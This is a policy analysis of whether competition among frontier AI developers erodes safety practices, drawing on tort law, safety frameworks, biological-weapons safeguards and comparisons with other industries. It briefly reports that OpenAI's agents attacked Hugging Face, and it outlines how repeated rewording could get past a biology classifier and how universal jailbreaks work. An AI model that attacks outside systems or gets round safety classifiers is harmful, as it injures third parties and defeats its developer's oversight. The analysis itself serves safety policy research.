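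Breaking a safety law can make a negligence case much easier to prove. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a person who violates a statute without an excuse is automatically negligent if the statute was meant to prevent that type of accident and to protect people like the victim. The victim of an attack would probably struggle to use a disclosure law this way, because a missing document rarely causes an accident. A developer that published a framework and ignored it would face more legal risk. California can fine the developer up to $1 million for each violation, and a claimant could use the broken promise as evidence of carelessness, even if that evidence was not conclusive.

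SB 813, which California's governor signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating expert auditors of AI systems as independent verification organisations. Developers don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive. Failing to comply with such a standard does not create liability by itself.

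Earlier versions of the bill would have given certification more legal weight. LegiPlex's bill summary, *California Senate Bill SB813*, describes a legal presumption that could have protected developers of certified models from liability. If auditors had based their certificates on ordinary industry practice, a developer could have gained that protection by doing what its rivals did. According to a California Assembly analysis, a later version would have created a commission to publish minimum compliance standards and "advanced safety standards" reflecting emerging best practices. The final law contains neither the presumption nor the two levels of standards, so a court can still find a practice inadequate after a clean audit.

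The final law still lets industry influence the criteria. The agency must revise them as technology, "widely recognized industry standards" and best practices change, which could raise or lower them. It must also form working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The safety experts may resist lowering the criteria, but the companies will know far more about what each test costs.

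### When practice feeds back into law

Gibson uses the term "doctrinal feedback" for the way the law and industry practice can keep changing each other. He imagines a doctor who is nearly sure that a swollen lymph node is only infected but orders an ultrasound to avoid a lawsuit. If enough doctors do the same, the ultrasound becomes normal practice and therefore part of reasonable care. A doctor who wants to avoid liability must then do something more, such as a biopsy, and the cycle starts again.

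Industry practice can ratchet a legal standard of care up or down only if courts base the standard on practice and practice consistently departs from what the standard requires. Gibson illustrates this with a speed limit that resets every day to the average speed of the previous day's traffic. The limit keeps rising if drivers always go slightly over it and keeps falling if they always go slightly under it.

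Suppose, with invented numbers, that the legal standard for testing a model starts at 10 weeks, which is also what a court would require if it ignored custom. In each round, every company tests for 10% less time than the standard. The court then sets a new standard, a weighted average of the companies' practice and its own judgement of 10 weeks. The last column shows what happens if the companies instead test for 10% more time than the standard.

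| Weight the court gives to practice | 10% less testing: standard after 5 rounds | 10% less testing: standard after 10 rounds | 10% more testing: standard after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.9 weeks | 3.5 weeks | 25.9 weeks |
| 90% | 6.9 weeks | 5.8 weeks | 18.6 weeks |
| Half | 9.1 weeks | 9.1 weeks | 11.1 weeks |
| None | 10 weeks | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |

If a court gives half the weight to its own judgement, safety margins stop declining after a loss of less than a week. This is the practical value of *The T. J. Hooper*. It is also why deferring to industry practice, as courts do with doctors, would be dangerous in an industry whose safety margins were shrinking.

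Gibson wrote mainly about rising standards. He thought systematic carelessness would ratchet the standard down in the same way, but he mentioned this only briefly and did not test it. To predict whether firms will take too much or too little care under an unclear rule, he relied on work by John Calfee and Richard Craswell. They found that firms tend to take too little care when doing so is very profitable and they are likely to escape liability even if they break the rule. Firms take too much care when extra care costs little and a court might hold them liable even if they had done enough.

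AI companies probably face both situations. If a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice, the conversation is on record, the family can sue, and an extra safeguard may cost little. Lawsuits should make companies more cautious about such harms, and the legal standard may rise. A catastrophe, by contrast, is unlikely in any given year, nobody may be able to trace it to a model, and the damage could far exceed what the company can pay. Every extra week of testing also shortens the company's lead. Companies therefore have reason to take too little care against the most serious harms, and the legal standard may fall as a result.

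The feedback depends on the industry being fairly uniform. Gibson notes that if some actors are cautious and others are not, there may never be enough of either to change the standard. Because AI has only a few leading developers, one company that keeps its safeguards may prevent a lax custom from forming. Under Hand's reasoning, a court could also hold the others to that company's safeguards.

Court decisions also come slowly, because most lawsuits settle and those that reach judgment take years. A developer may release a dozen models in that time, so the law will usually lag behind a decline in testing. In the meantime, a company's lawyers will try to predict how a court would rule, and they can cite a rival's uneventful launch as reassurance.

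### Removing a safeguard

A company that drops a safeguard is in a weaker legal position than one that never had it. If it used a classifier for a year, for example, it has shown that the classifier was available and affordable, and its records probably include the reasons it was needed. In American federal courts, a claimant cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, partly because allowing this could discourage repairs. That rule does not protect a company that removed a safeguard before the accident.

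Removing a safeguard isn't negligent in itself. The company may have replaced it with something better, or learned that it blocked thousands of legitimate biologists and hardly any attackers. But a company whose only recorded reason is that a rival had no such safeguard would be relying on industry custom alone, which Holmes rejected as a sufficient defense more than a century ago.

Two jurisdictions require a record of some of these decisions. California gives large developers thirty days to publish a materially changed framework with a justification, and companies that sign the EU's Code must send each update to the EU's AI Office. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, points out that neither rule requires companies to list what changed. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of companies' safety frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The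 companies' own accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, and weakened commitments were more likely to go unmentioned than strengthened ones (70% against 52%).

These figures concern written policies, and a company can weaken its text without changing its practice. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became weaker in one way and stronger in another. He used a language model for the first round of coding, and nobody else coded the changes independently. Even so, a claimant's lawyer comparing two versions of a framework would probably find weakened commitments that the company never announced.

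This legal exposure makes it harder for a company to weaken its safeguards when its rivals do, but it may also discourage the company from adopting them. Lawyers may advise calling a new safeguard an experiment, or writing the framework in vaguer terms, because they expect the safeguard to become evidence if the company later removes it. Kierans and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, can already carry weight in negligence cases, and that thorough documentation reduces a careful company's liability. They cite research in the nuclear industry in which judges, lawyers and insurers supported this. Both effects are plausible, since good records help a company show that it kept its safeguards but can also be used against it if it dropped them.

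### When another model would have done the same harm

A claimant who proves that a company was careless normally also has to show that the harm would not have happened without that carelessness. The company can reply that the attacker would have used a rival's model instead.

In the earlier example of would-be cyberattackers, a classifier cut attacks only from 100 a year to 51, because 46 of the people it blocked succeeded with an unprotected rival model. Suppose the company carelessly removes the classifier and the victims of all 100 attacks sue. The classifier would have prevented 49 of the attacks, but nobody can tell which ones. Each victim can therefore show only a 49% chance that the classifier would have spared them, and civil courts normally require proof that this was more likely than not. Every victim loses, although removing the classifier nearly doubled the number of attacks.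 If two fewer attackers had managed to switch, the chance would be 51% and the company could be liable for all 100 attacks.

Some American courts avoid this kind of cliff in medical cases by awarding damages for a lost chance of recovery. The same approach here would make the company pay 49% of each victim's loss, which is close to the harm it caused. A court would have to extend the idea from patients to victims of crime.

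Courts have already relaxed the ordinary rule on proving causation in asbestos cases. Many workers inhaled fibres from several manufacturers' products over decades, and no doctor could tell whose fibres had caused a worker's cancer. If each manufacturer could blame the others, the worker would get nothing. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), the California Supreme Court allowed a claimant to succeed by showing that the defendant's product was a substantial factor in the risk of developing cancer. Britain's House of Lords reached a similar result in 2002 for employers who had materially increased the risk.

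The analogy fits best when an attacker has used several models. If one model designed the attack and another removed its flaws, as in the experiments on combining models, both contributed, much as several manufacturers' fibres did. If each model supplied a complete plan that would have worked alone, American courts have an older rule, developed partly from cases in which two fires merged and burned down a house. In those cases, each fire counts as a cause even though either would have been enough.

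The analogy is weaker when the attacker used only one model and could have used another. Fibres from every manufacturer had entered the worker's lungs, whereas the rival's model played no part in the attack. The developer can only guess that the attack would have happened anyway, and a sceptical jury might reject that argument, since the attacker might not have known about the other model or managed to run it. But if several equally capable open models were well known and easy to use, the argument would be hard to rebut. A rival's release can therefore protect a careless company even in a court that does not accept industry custom as an excuse.

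The company can also blame the attacker, since courts are sometimes reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's crime. Kierans and colleagues propose following the nuclear industry, where operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if their own security was inadequate. Under that rule, a developer could not escape liability just because a criminal made the request, but the claimant would still have to answer the argument about the rival's model.

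## How stricter practices spread between AI firms

Companies can copy a rival's caution as well as its shortcuts. The case for a ratchet depends on whether they copy caution less readily than shortcuts, and whether the stricter practices last. At least three times since 2023, one AI company has adopted a stricter practice and others have then done something similar. These practices were publishing safety frameworks, protecting against biological weapons, and limiting who can use a model's hacking abilities. The order of events does not prove copying, because companies with similar models face similar dangers at about the same time, and governments were pressing all of them.

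### The first safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, the year METR introduced the idea. OpenAI followed within months. Google DeepMind published its first version in May 2024, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). That month, sixteen companies promised at a government summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published one.

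OpenAI's framework is the best evidence that one company followed another, because it came well before the Seoul summit. But OpenAI could have taken the idea from METR, and governments were already interested in frontier models. Google DeepMind's framework appeared in the same month as the summit, so either the summit or other companies' example could explain it.

For the other companies, the Seoul promise to governments seems to have mattered more than Anthropic's example. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* counted thirteen further companies that had signalled they would publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published that month, and xAI released a draft. Companies that were only imitating a rival would be unlikely to finish in the same month. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, all twelve companies that had published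 had made the Seoul promise, while Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published. But Mistral, Zhipu AI and several other signatories had still not published, and the companies that signed may have been the ones most willing to write a framework anyway.

Anthropic probably had more influence on what the documents contained. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, as Anthropic's did. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a forum post critical of the company, still credits it with going first and describes the other leading companies' frameworks as their own versions of its policy.

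### What the companies left uncopied

The companies copied the outline of a framework much more readily than its strongest provisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. A company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

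| Part of the framework | Median company | Best provisions of all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy each other most easily because appointing a risk officer or hiring an auditor requires no scientific breakthrough. Only Anthropic gave a detailed description of an executive responsible for risk, and eight companies scored zero on that criterion. G42, an Emirati company, promised annual outside audits of whether it follows its framework, but most of the others promised far less. But in risk analysis, even the best provisions score poorly, so companies may first have to invent better methods.

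The 54% is a rough guide to how much companies could achieve by copying each other. Nobody has shown that one company could carry out all the best provisions together, and the scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Sixteen of the 65 best scores came from companies outside the five leading developers, and a company with weaker models can promise a lot because it may never have to act on the promise. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had also helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

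### Biological weapons safeguards in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used for any earlier model. The protections were meant to stop people using the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to stop criminals stealing its weights. Classifiers checked requests and answers in real time. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, so that a thief would need a long time to copy them and might be noticed.

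Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biology and chemistry and activated the safeguards its framework requires at that level.

| Date | Company | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | OpenAI | Reports that its deep research model, without safeguards, is close to helping novices make known biological threats |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Judges o3 and o4-mini below High, but adds a biology monitor |
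| May 2025 | Anthropic | Releases Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections |
| June 2025 | OpenAI | Warns that it expects coming models to reach High |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Treats ChatGPT agent as High |
| August 2025 | Google | Releases Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which may have reached an early-warning level |

OpenAI was preparing before Anthropic acted. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the safeguards as the product of more than a year of work on biological and chemical risk. CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* reports that the April monitor already blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in simulated tests. The test didn't account for people who try again with different wording. If each new wording had an independent 1.3% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would be 12% after ten tries and 48% after fifty. In June,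 Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI said the company needed "near perfection", according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). He already expected some successors of o3 to reach the High level.

The July step also changed the safeguards, not only the label. Through its training alone, the model gave safe answers to 88% of prompts that biologists had written to trick it into giving dangerous information, up from 78% for o4-mini. A second monitor then checked any conversation about biology, and staff could ban users who kept asking for such information.

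Anthropic may have had more influence on how OpenAI handled uncertainty about a model's risks. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the company had not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed the protections and adopted them as a precaution. OpenAI likewise had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and said it was also acting as a precaution. Both companies offered rewards to outsiders who found a universal jailbreak, a single method that repeatedly gets around the safeguards. Anthropic had said it hoped its report would help other developers build similar protections. But OpenAI could have reached the precautionary approach from its own results, especially after finding that deep research was close to the threshold.

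Google's warning fits the explanation that similar models reached similar capabilities at about the same time. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reports that Google's review found the model might give poorly resourced attackers significant technical help with such weapons. Google applied thresholds from its own framework, first published a year before Anthropic activated ASL-3.

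OpenAI would probably have strengthened its biological safeguards in 2025 without Anthropic, but Anthropic's example may have made it harder to treat a doubtful result as reassuring. It did not have that effect on xAI, which released Grok 4 in July without a model card (a short public account of a model and its testing), although the company's framework promised to share evaluation results.

A company that follows a rival may also match only the safeguards outsiders can see. Customers can notice a refusal, but they cannot inspect the protection of model weights. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical post about the July release, criticizes OpenAI for not stating whether it had put its High security controls in place. The post adds that the standard is so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim that it had.

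### Restricted access to hacking abilities

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected users access to Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI later limited the cyber capabilities available to customers in GPT-6 Astra, and in November Google gave cyber defenders first access to Gemini 4 Carbon. Within about seven months, all three leading companies had withheld some of their models' abilities from most customers.

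OpenAI had several reasons to do this that were unrelated to Anthropic. Between June and August, the US government asked it to stagger a release, its agents attacked Hugging Face, and its tests could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. The dates therefore don't show how much Anthropic's example influenced OpenAI.

The idea of restricted access also predates Mythos. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) described plans to give vetted institutions more helpful models than the public would get. A month later, OpenAI was building such a programme for ChatGPT agent. Approved researchers would get detailed answers to questions that have both peaceful and harmful uses, although the model would still refuse to help make weapons. Anthropic may have copied the method from OpenAI, or both may have borrowed it from industries that check buyers of dangerous goods.

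Anthropic may have shown its rivals that a company could restrict a leading model for months and survive commercially. Amodei said the company lost part of its lead, but it remained at the frontier. Rival executives would learn more from that example than from any argument about safety, though there is no public evidence that OpenAI's executives relied on it.

Anthropic at first kept the whole model from most customers, while OpenAI sold Astra but withheld certain abilities. By November Anthropic was doing something similar, selling Fable to everyone and keeping Mythos for verified organisations. This approach costs a company much less than withholding a model, so other companies are more likely to adopt it.

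### Why a company would raise its standards

Restricted access can appeal to customers. A bank that uses a model to find flaws in its software has good reason to want criminals kept away from the same abilities. Strong security also helps to win business customers, because they share confidential data with the developer. Anthropic describes many of its ASL-3 security controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access to model weights, as established practice at other security-conscious organisations, which means it copied them from outside the AI industry.

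Customer trust gives developers less incentive to run tests that customers cannot see, such as those for catastrophic misuse. In 2025 OpenAI predicted that safety and security would become services that attract investors, referring mainly to new companies that sell protection. The prediction doesn't show that a developer earns back the cost of its own safeguards.

Reputation can matter even if customers don't notice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cites research suggesting that companies often respond to public assessment, particularly when it affects recruitment or their relations with regulators. That fits Amodei's claim that rivals adopt a practice after losing recruits because they lacked it. Published scores also make it harder for a company to call a commitment impractical when a competitor has already made it.

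Companies also fear that one firm's accident will bring regulation on all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a biological attack using any company's model would lead to rules costing each of four developers $5 billion. A classifier that costs $20 million a year lowers the yearly chance of an attack using one developer's model by 0.3 percentage points. This saves each of the four companies $15 million a year on average, or $60 million in total, so a developer wouldn't buy the classifier for this reason alone. If a company that has already built one publishes the design, and this halves the cost for its rivals to $10 million, each rival gains by installing it. Sharing safeguards can therefore serve a company's own interest, because it would also face the new rules after an attack using a rival's model.

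In the same example, three-quarters of the benefit goes to competitors, which is why companies hold back. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* states that certain mitigations would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. A company that believes this has a reason to wait for the others.

Companies have less reason to delay stricter practices when they expect a law to require them. A company that will have to meet a requirement next year gains only a few months by waiting, while adopting it early may give the company some influence over the rule by showing what is practical. METR quotes a provision in the EU's Code of Practice that requires companies to define at least one level of risk their model has not yet reached, which makes them plan beyond their current models. Developers that already do this have a commercial reason to want the rule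 to apply to their rivals too.

### How long stricter practices lasted

For a ratchet, stricter practices should fade faster than lapses do. The record since 2023 is short and doesn't show this consistently.

| Change | Direction | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic promises not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards (September 2023) | Stricter | Dropped after 29 months |
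| Google DeepMind writes that its protocols may depend on others adopting similar ones (February 2025) | Looser | Removed after seven months |
| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card (spring 2025) | Looser | Cards and fuller reports for later models that year |
| Anthropic runs classifiers against biological weapons (May 2025) | Stricter | Still running in October 2026 |
| Anthropic restricts access to Mythos (April 2026) | Stricter | Continued for a version with fewer safeguards in November 2026 |

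Safeguards already in use lasted better than promises about what companies would do later. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the ASL-3 protections if it found that Claude Opus 4 didn't need them, but a year and a half later it was still improving its classifiers. OpenAI applied the High safeguards again the next month, to the reasoning version of GPT-5, according to the *GPT-5* system card. A company has already paid to build such a safeguard, and its lawyers would not want to have to explain its removal. A promise to stop is easy to make but hard to keep when a dangerous model is nearly finished.

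The biological safeguards also survived a fairly hard test. If open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026, people had probably been able to download a model as capable as Claude Opus 4 for many months. By the marginal-risk argument, the companies could have dropped the protections on their older models. But the protections still had a purpose because the companies' newer models were more capable. The test would be harder if a rival released an equally capable model without protections.

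Disclosure is the clearest case of a temporary lapse. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had promised a model card a week earlier but had not yet published it. OpenAI had released its deep research model weeks before publishing the system card. Experts feared that companies were going back on their promises. But Google published a card for Deep Think on 1 August, and in November it issued a separate report on how it tested Gemini 3 Pro against its framework. The example of other companies may have helped, but so may press attention to the missing card.

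Outsiders mostly learn about lapses that somebody caught, which companies have the strongest reason to correct, and about stricter practices, which companies announce themselves. If a company quietly shortened a test in 2025 and never lengthened it again, the change would fit the ratchet pattern but would not appear in the table.

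## Falling standards under competition in other industries

AI companies publish too little about their testing for outsiders to measure how the companies respond to one another. Some older industries have to report their decisions to a government, which lets researchers check whether firms lower their standards when competition increases. American mortgage lenders lowered their standards under competition before the crash of 2007, and New York garages that test car emissions did so to a smaller extent. American airlines mostly did not lower theirs after the government let them compete on fares and routes in 1978.

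### Mortgage lenders and new rivals

A lender's denial rate, the share of loan applications it turns down, is a rough measure of its standards. *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2009) analysed more than 50 million applications from 387 American metropolitan areas between 2000 and 2006. Over those years subprime loans, which go to riskier borrowers, grew from 9% to 20% of new mortgages.

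For each area and year, the researchers compared the share of applications that went to lenders new to the area with the denial rate of lenders already there, adjusting for house prices, income, unemployment and lasting differences between areas. When newcomers' share of the subprime market was 10 percentage points higher, existing subprime lenders' denial rate, which averaged 51%, was about 1.5 points lower. They therefore approved about 15 more applicants in every thousand. Among prime lenders, who serve safer borrowers, the drop was only 0.2 points and barely distinguishable from zero.

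Dell'Ariccia and colleagues think newcomers forced local lenders to cut their standards, partly because the newcomers could borrow more cheaply (at about 2.7%, against 2.9%). They attribute the difference between the prime and subprime markets to information. Any lender can check a prime borrower's credit history, so it can judge the borrower without worrying much about what its rivals know. Subprime borrowers are harder to judge, and lenders screen them carefully partly to avoid people their rivals have already rejected. In a boom, more applicants are new to the market and fewer are other lenders' rejects, so careful screening seems less worthwhile.

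The entry result has several weaknesses. Newcomers may have attracted the riskiest applicants, in which case existing lenders would have rejected fewer people without relaxing their standards. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues adjusted for changes in the applicants in another test but used unadjusted denial rates in this one. They also counted a lender as existing if it was active in the area at the start of the year, so a lax lender that entered in 2003 counted as existing in 2004 and could lower the group's average denial rate. They warn against reading their estimates as simply causal.

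The study's emphasis also changed before publication. In the first version, Dell'Ariccia, Laeven and Igan (2008) reported that large new lenders had triggered the decline in existing banks' standards. In the published article, Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2012) emphasised growing demand for credit and treated its supply mainly as something to control for.

Lenders also relaxed standards more where they could pass on the risk. Where the share of loans sold within a year was 10 percentage points higher, subprime denial rates were about 1.2 points lower before 2004 and 2.3 points lower from 2004 on. The 1.5-point difference associated with new rivals falls between these two figures.

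### What brought lending standards back

Subprime standards did not recover when conditions first worsened. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in mid-2004, and by 2005 prime lenders were rejecting many more applicants, but subprime lenders were not. Subprime denial rates rose only slightly in 2006. One explanation is that most subprime loans started with a low introductory rate, which hid the higher cost from both borrowers and lenders.

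Lending standards rose again when the housing market crashed. As house prices fell, borrowers who could not afford their payments could no longer refinance, and investors stopped buying the loans. New Century, one of the largest subprime lenders, filed for bankruptcy in April 2007, and within about a year subprime lending had almost stopped. In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which requires lenders to check that borrowers can repay, and the detailed rules took effect in 2014. Standards had already risen before the law passed, so it does not explain the recovery, though it may have kept them from falling again.

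Mortgage lending looks more like a race to the bottom than a ratchet, because standards rose quickly once nobody would pay for lax loans. But they rose partly because careless lenders went out of business, so the recovery is weak evidence about whether a surviving company would have restored its old standards by choice.

### Emissions tests in New York

New York requires regular emissions tests, which licensed private garages carry out. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce et al., 2013) found that owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. A garage that loses a customer also loses repair work, which can be worth $2,000 a year or more.

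"Customer-Driven Misconduct: How Competition Corrupts Business Practices" studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010 and counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles. After adjusting for the neighbourhood and the car's make, model, age and mileage, it found that each extra rival raised the chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points. The average pass rate was 93%, so this increase amounts to roughly one in a hundred of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival seemed to have about three times that effect, and later ones had progressively less, up to the fifth or sixth.

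Several comparisons suggest that stations were trying to keep customers:

- Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours.
- Leniency did not rise for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.
- Competition raised the pass rate of cars built from 1996 to 2000 by 0.25 points per rival, but had almost no effect on newer cars, for which the rules made one common trick harder.

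Stations cheated by clearing a car's stored fault codes, which also resets several indicators that show whether its emissions system has finished checking itself. Cars built before 2001 could pass with up to two indicators still reset, while newer cars could have only one. The stricter rule probably removed most of the opportunity to cheat, although newer cars also fail less often, so a lenient station has fewer failures to overlook.

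On Bennett and colleagues' figures, the typical new station was slightly stricter than its established neighbours, although they conclude that new stations led the race to the bottom. New stations' pass rates rose about four times as fast with each extra rival, but were about one percentage point lower than those of established stations when there were no rivals nearby. New stations were therefore more lenient only when they had five or more close rivals, and the average station had 1.6.

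The overall effect was small. Bennett and colleagues estimate that competition at this distance accounted for at least 39,000 extra passes in four years, about 2% of the number of failures. They acknowledge that they can't prove competition caused the extra passes, since garages don't choose their locations at random.

The data cover only four years, and Bennett and colleagues did not study whether a station became stricter again after a lenient rival closed. Inspections alone did not prevent the cheating. In 2010 the state audited every station at least once, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

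This study and the mortgage study show what happens when a firm has more competitors. Neither measured how lax those competitors were, so they are weaker evidence of copying than a firm's response to one competitor's conduct would be.

### Airlines after 1978

When the US government stopped controlling fares and routes, critics expected airlines to save money on maintenance and pilots. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), a review of the research, describes a study of 42 jet engines which found that airlines waited longer between workshop visits after deregulation, but the engines were no more likely to shut down. Accidents per departure fell by 54% between 1970–78 and 1979–85, and those that began with equipment failure fell by 71%.

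Rose found that accident rates up to 1990 stayed close to the trend from before deregulation, though they were slightly above it in the last four years of that period. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage, 1999), which used data up to 1996, was less reassuring. Deaths per passenger mile had mostly kept falling, but accidents per departure had levelled off since about 1980, well above the level projected from the 1960s and 1970s. Longer flights explain part of the difference between the two measures, since most accidents happen at take-off or landing.

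Savage doubted that deregulation had stopped the improvement in airline safety. The big gains of the 1960s had come from jets and better air traffic control, and airlines in 1996 were still flying many of the same types of aircraft as in 1980. He estimated that deregulation caused 9 to 12 extra aviation deaths a year but saved 200 to 300 lives a year by persuading people to fly instead of drive.

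Financial pressure did seem to affect safety at individual airlines. Rose, in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that less profitable ones had more accidents, especially among the smaller ones. An operating margin 5 percentage points higher went with about 5% fewer accidents the next year. The evidence on new airlines is mixed. One study Rose describes estimated that their passengers were more than ten times as likely to die as passengers on established airlines, but only 3 of the 19 new airlines had a fatal accident, and each had just one. Another study, which Savage describes, found no sign that new airlines were less safe.

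The government had removed its economic controls on airlines but kept its safety rules, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces. An airline could not legally match a rival that skipped required maintenance. The effect of these rules is easiest to see among commuter airlines, which fly small aircraft to minor airports. In 1978 the FAA tightened their rules on maintenance, training and equipment, after an effort that began years before deregulation. The table gives passenger deaths per million boardings, from Northwestern University slides (2012).

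| Commuter airlines | 1970–78 | 1979–85 | 1986–88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 largest | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Next 30 | 3.27 | 1.21 | 0.33 |
| All others | 13.32 | 4.08 | 4.67 |

The largest companies already met most of the new requirements, and their record barely changed at first. The others' records improved by more than 60%. This is consistent with the rules raising standards at the least careful firms, although commuter airlines were also replacing piston-engine aircraft with safer turboprops.

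Accidents also put pressure on airlines and the FAA. After a fire brought down a ValuJet aircraft near Miami in 1996, reporters exposed the airline's poor maintenance, ValuJet had to stop flying, and senior FAA officials left their jobs. Rose also suggests that insurers and customers may penalise airlines with bad records. Long-run accident trends reflect the combined effects of the regulator, publicity and insurers, so the commuter figures are the best evidence here that rules improved safety.

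### Which findings apply to frontier AI

| | Mortgage lending | Emissions tests | Airlines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors | About 200 lenders in a typical area | 1.6 stations within 0.2 miles | Dozens | A handful of leading developers |
| Who suffers from a lapse | Borrowers and whoever holds the loan | People who breathe the exhaust | Passengers and the airline | Mostly outsiders |
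| When a lapse shows | After months or years | Rarely traceable to a station | Often at once, in a crash | Possibly only after a disaster |
| Outside inspection | Government supervision, with gaps | Yearly audits | A regulator that can ground an airline | A few evaluators, mostly by agreement |
| What restored or held standards | A crash, then a law | A stricter rule for newer cars | Safety rules and public accidents | Unknown |

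The emissions study probably applies best to refusals. Customers dislike them and can easily switch to a more permissive model, as drivers could switch garages. Businesses that have built their software around one developer's model are more like the owners of luxury cars, so the developer has less reason to be lenient with them.

Tests for catastrophic misuse are like airline maintenance in that customers can't see either. Airlines did less of some maintenance after deregulation without any measurable loss of safety, which supports AI companies' claim that shorter tests can be as good as longer ones. But engineers could count how often engines shut down in flight, and AI companies have no comparable record for catastrophic misuse. Airlines also still had to follow the same safety rules as their competitors.

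The small number of frontier developers does not in itself protect standards, since in New York a station's first few rivals had the largest effect. Carmakers are also few and large, and Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* reports on a statistical study that links fiercer competition among them to more emissions cheating.

Loan sales are a more worrying precedent. Lenders were less careful with loans they sold, when somebody else would bear the losses, than with loans they kept. Most of the harm from a catastrophic AI failure would likewise fall on people outside the company.

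A rule that made car emissions tests harder to manipulate seems to have removed the effect of competition in New York. AI companies could benefit from similar rules, but New York's regulators already knew what counted as a polluting car and which trick to prevent. Nobody has an equally settled test for whether an AI model could help cause a catastrophe. The FAA also benefited from slow change because it oversaw many of the same types of aircraft for decades, whereas a rule written for one AI model may be out of date within months.

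The least comforting comparison is how standards recovered. Mortgage lenders raised theirs after huge losses, and the case against ValuJet became overwhelming only after a crash. AI companies tightened their controls after the attack on Hugging Face, so smaller incidents may sometimes be enough. But if an engineered pandemic were the first clear sign that a test was inadequate, stricter testing afterwards would not undo the harm.

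## Measuring whether one firm's safety practices affect another's

Claims that one AI company's lapse caused another's usually rest on which came first, but that order alone doesn't show that a change in one firm's safety practice caused a change in another's. In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, people were more likely to play unsafely after their opponent did, but nobody seems to have run a comparable test on real AI companies.

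### Why parallel change does not prove contagion

A common shock can make several companies act at once. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In the two weeks before that, Anthropic published a separate document on complying with such laws and xAI published a new version of its framework, according to Zhu's record of documents. Both companies were probably meeting the same deadline, but the dates alone could suggest that xAI had followed Anthropic.

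Companies can also change their safety practices at about the same time because they are similar, as may have happened with the biological weapons safeguards of 2025. If an early promise proves unworkable once models reach a certain capability, several companies may drop it at about the same time without reacting to one another.

Even when companies influence each other, it is hard to measure how much. In 1993 the economist Charles Manski called this the reflection problem, comparing it to watching a person move in front of a mirror. Somebody who knew nothing about mirrors could not tell whether the person's movements caused the reflection's or the reverse.

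Suppose two firms change their testing time by A and B weeks. Each firm's change is *s* weeks because of outside pressure, plus a fraction *b* of the other firm's change. Then A = *s* + *b* × B and B = *s* + *b* × A, so both firms change their testing time by *s*/(1 − *b*) weeks. Very different values of *s* and *b* can produce the same change.

| Outside pressure on each firm | Influence of the rival (*b*) | What both firms do | What B does if a rule stops A from cutting |
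|---|---|---|---|
| Cut 2 weeks | 0 | Cut 2 weeks | Cuts 2 weeks |
| Cut 1 week | 0.5 | Cut 2 weeks | Cuts 1 week |
| Cut half a week | 0.75 | Cut 2 weeks | Cuts half a week |

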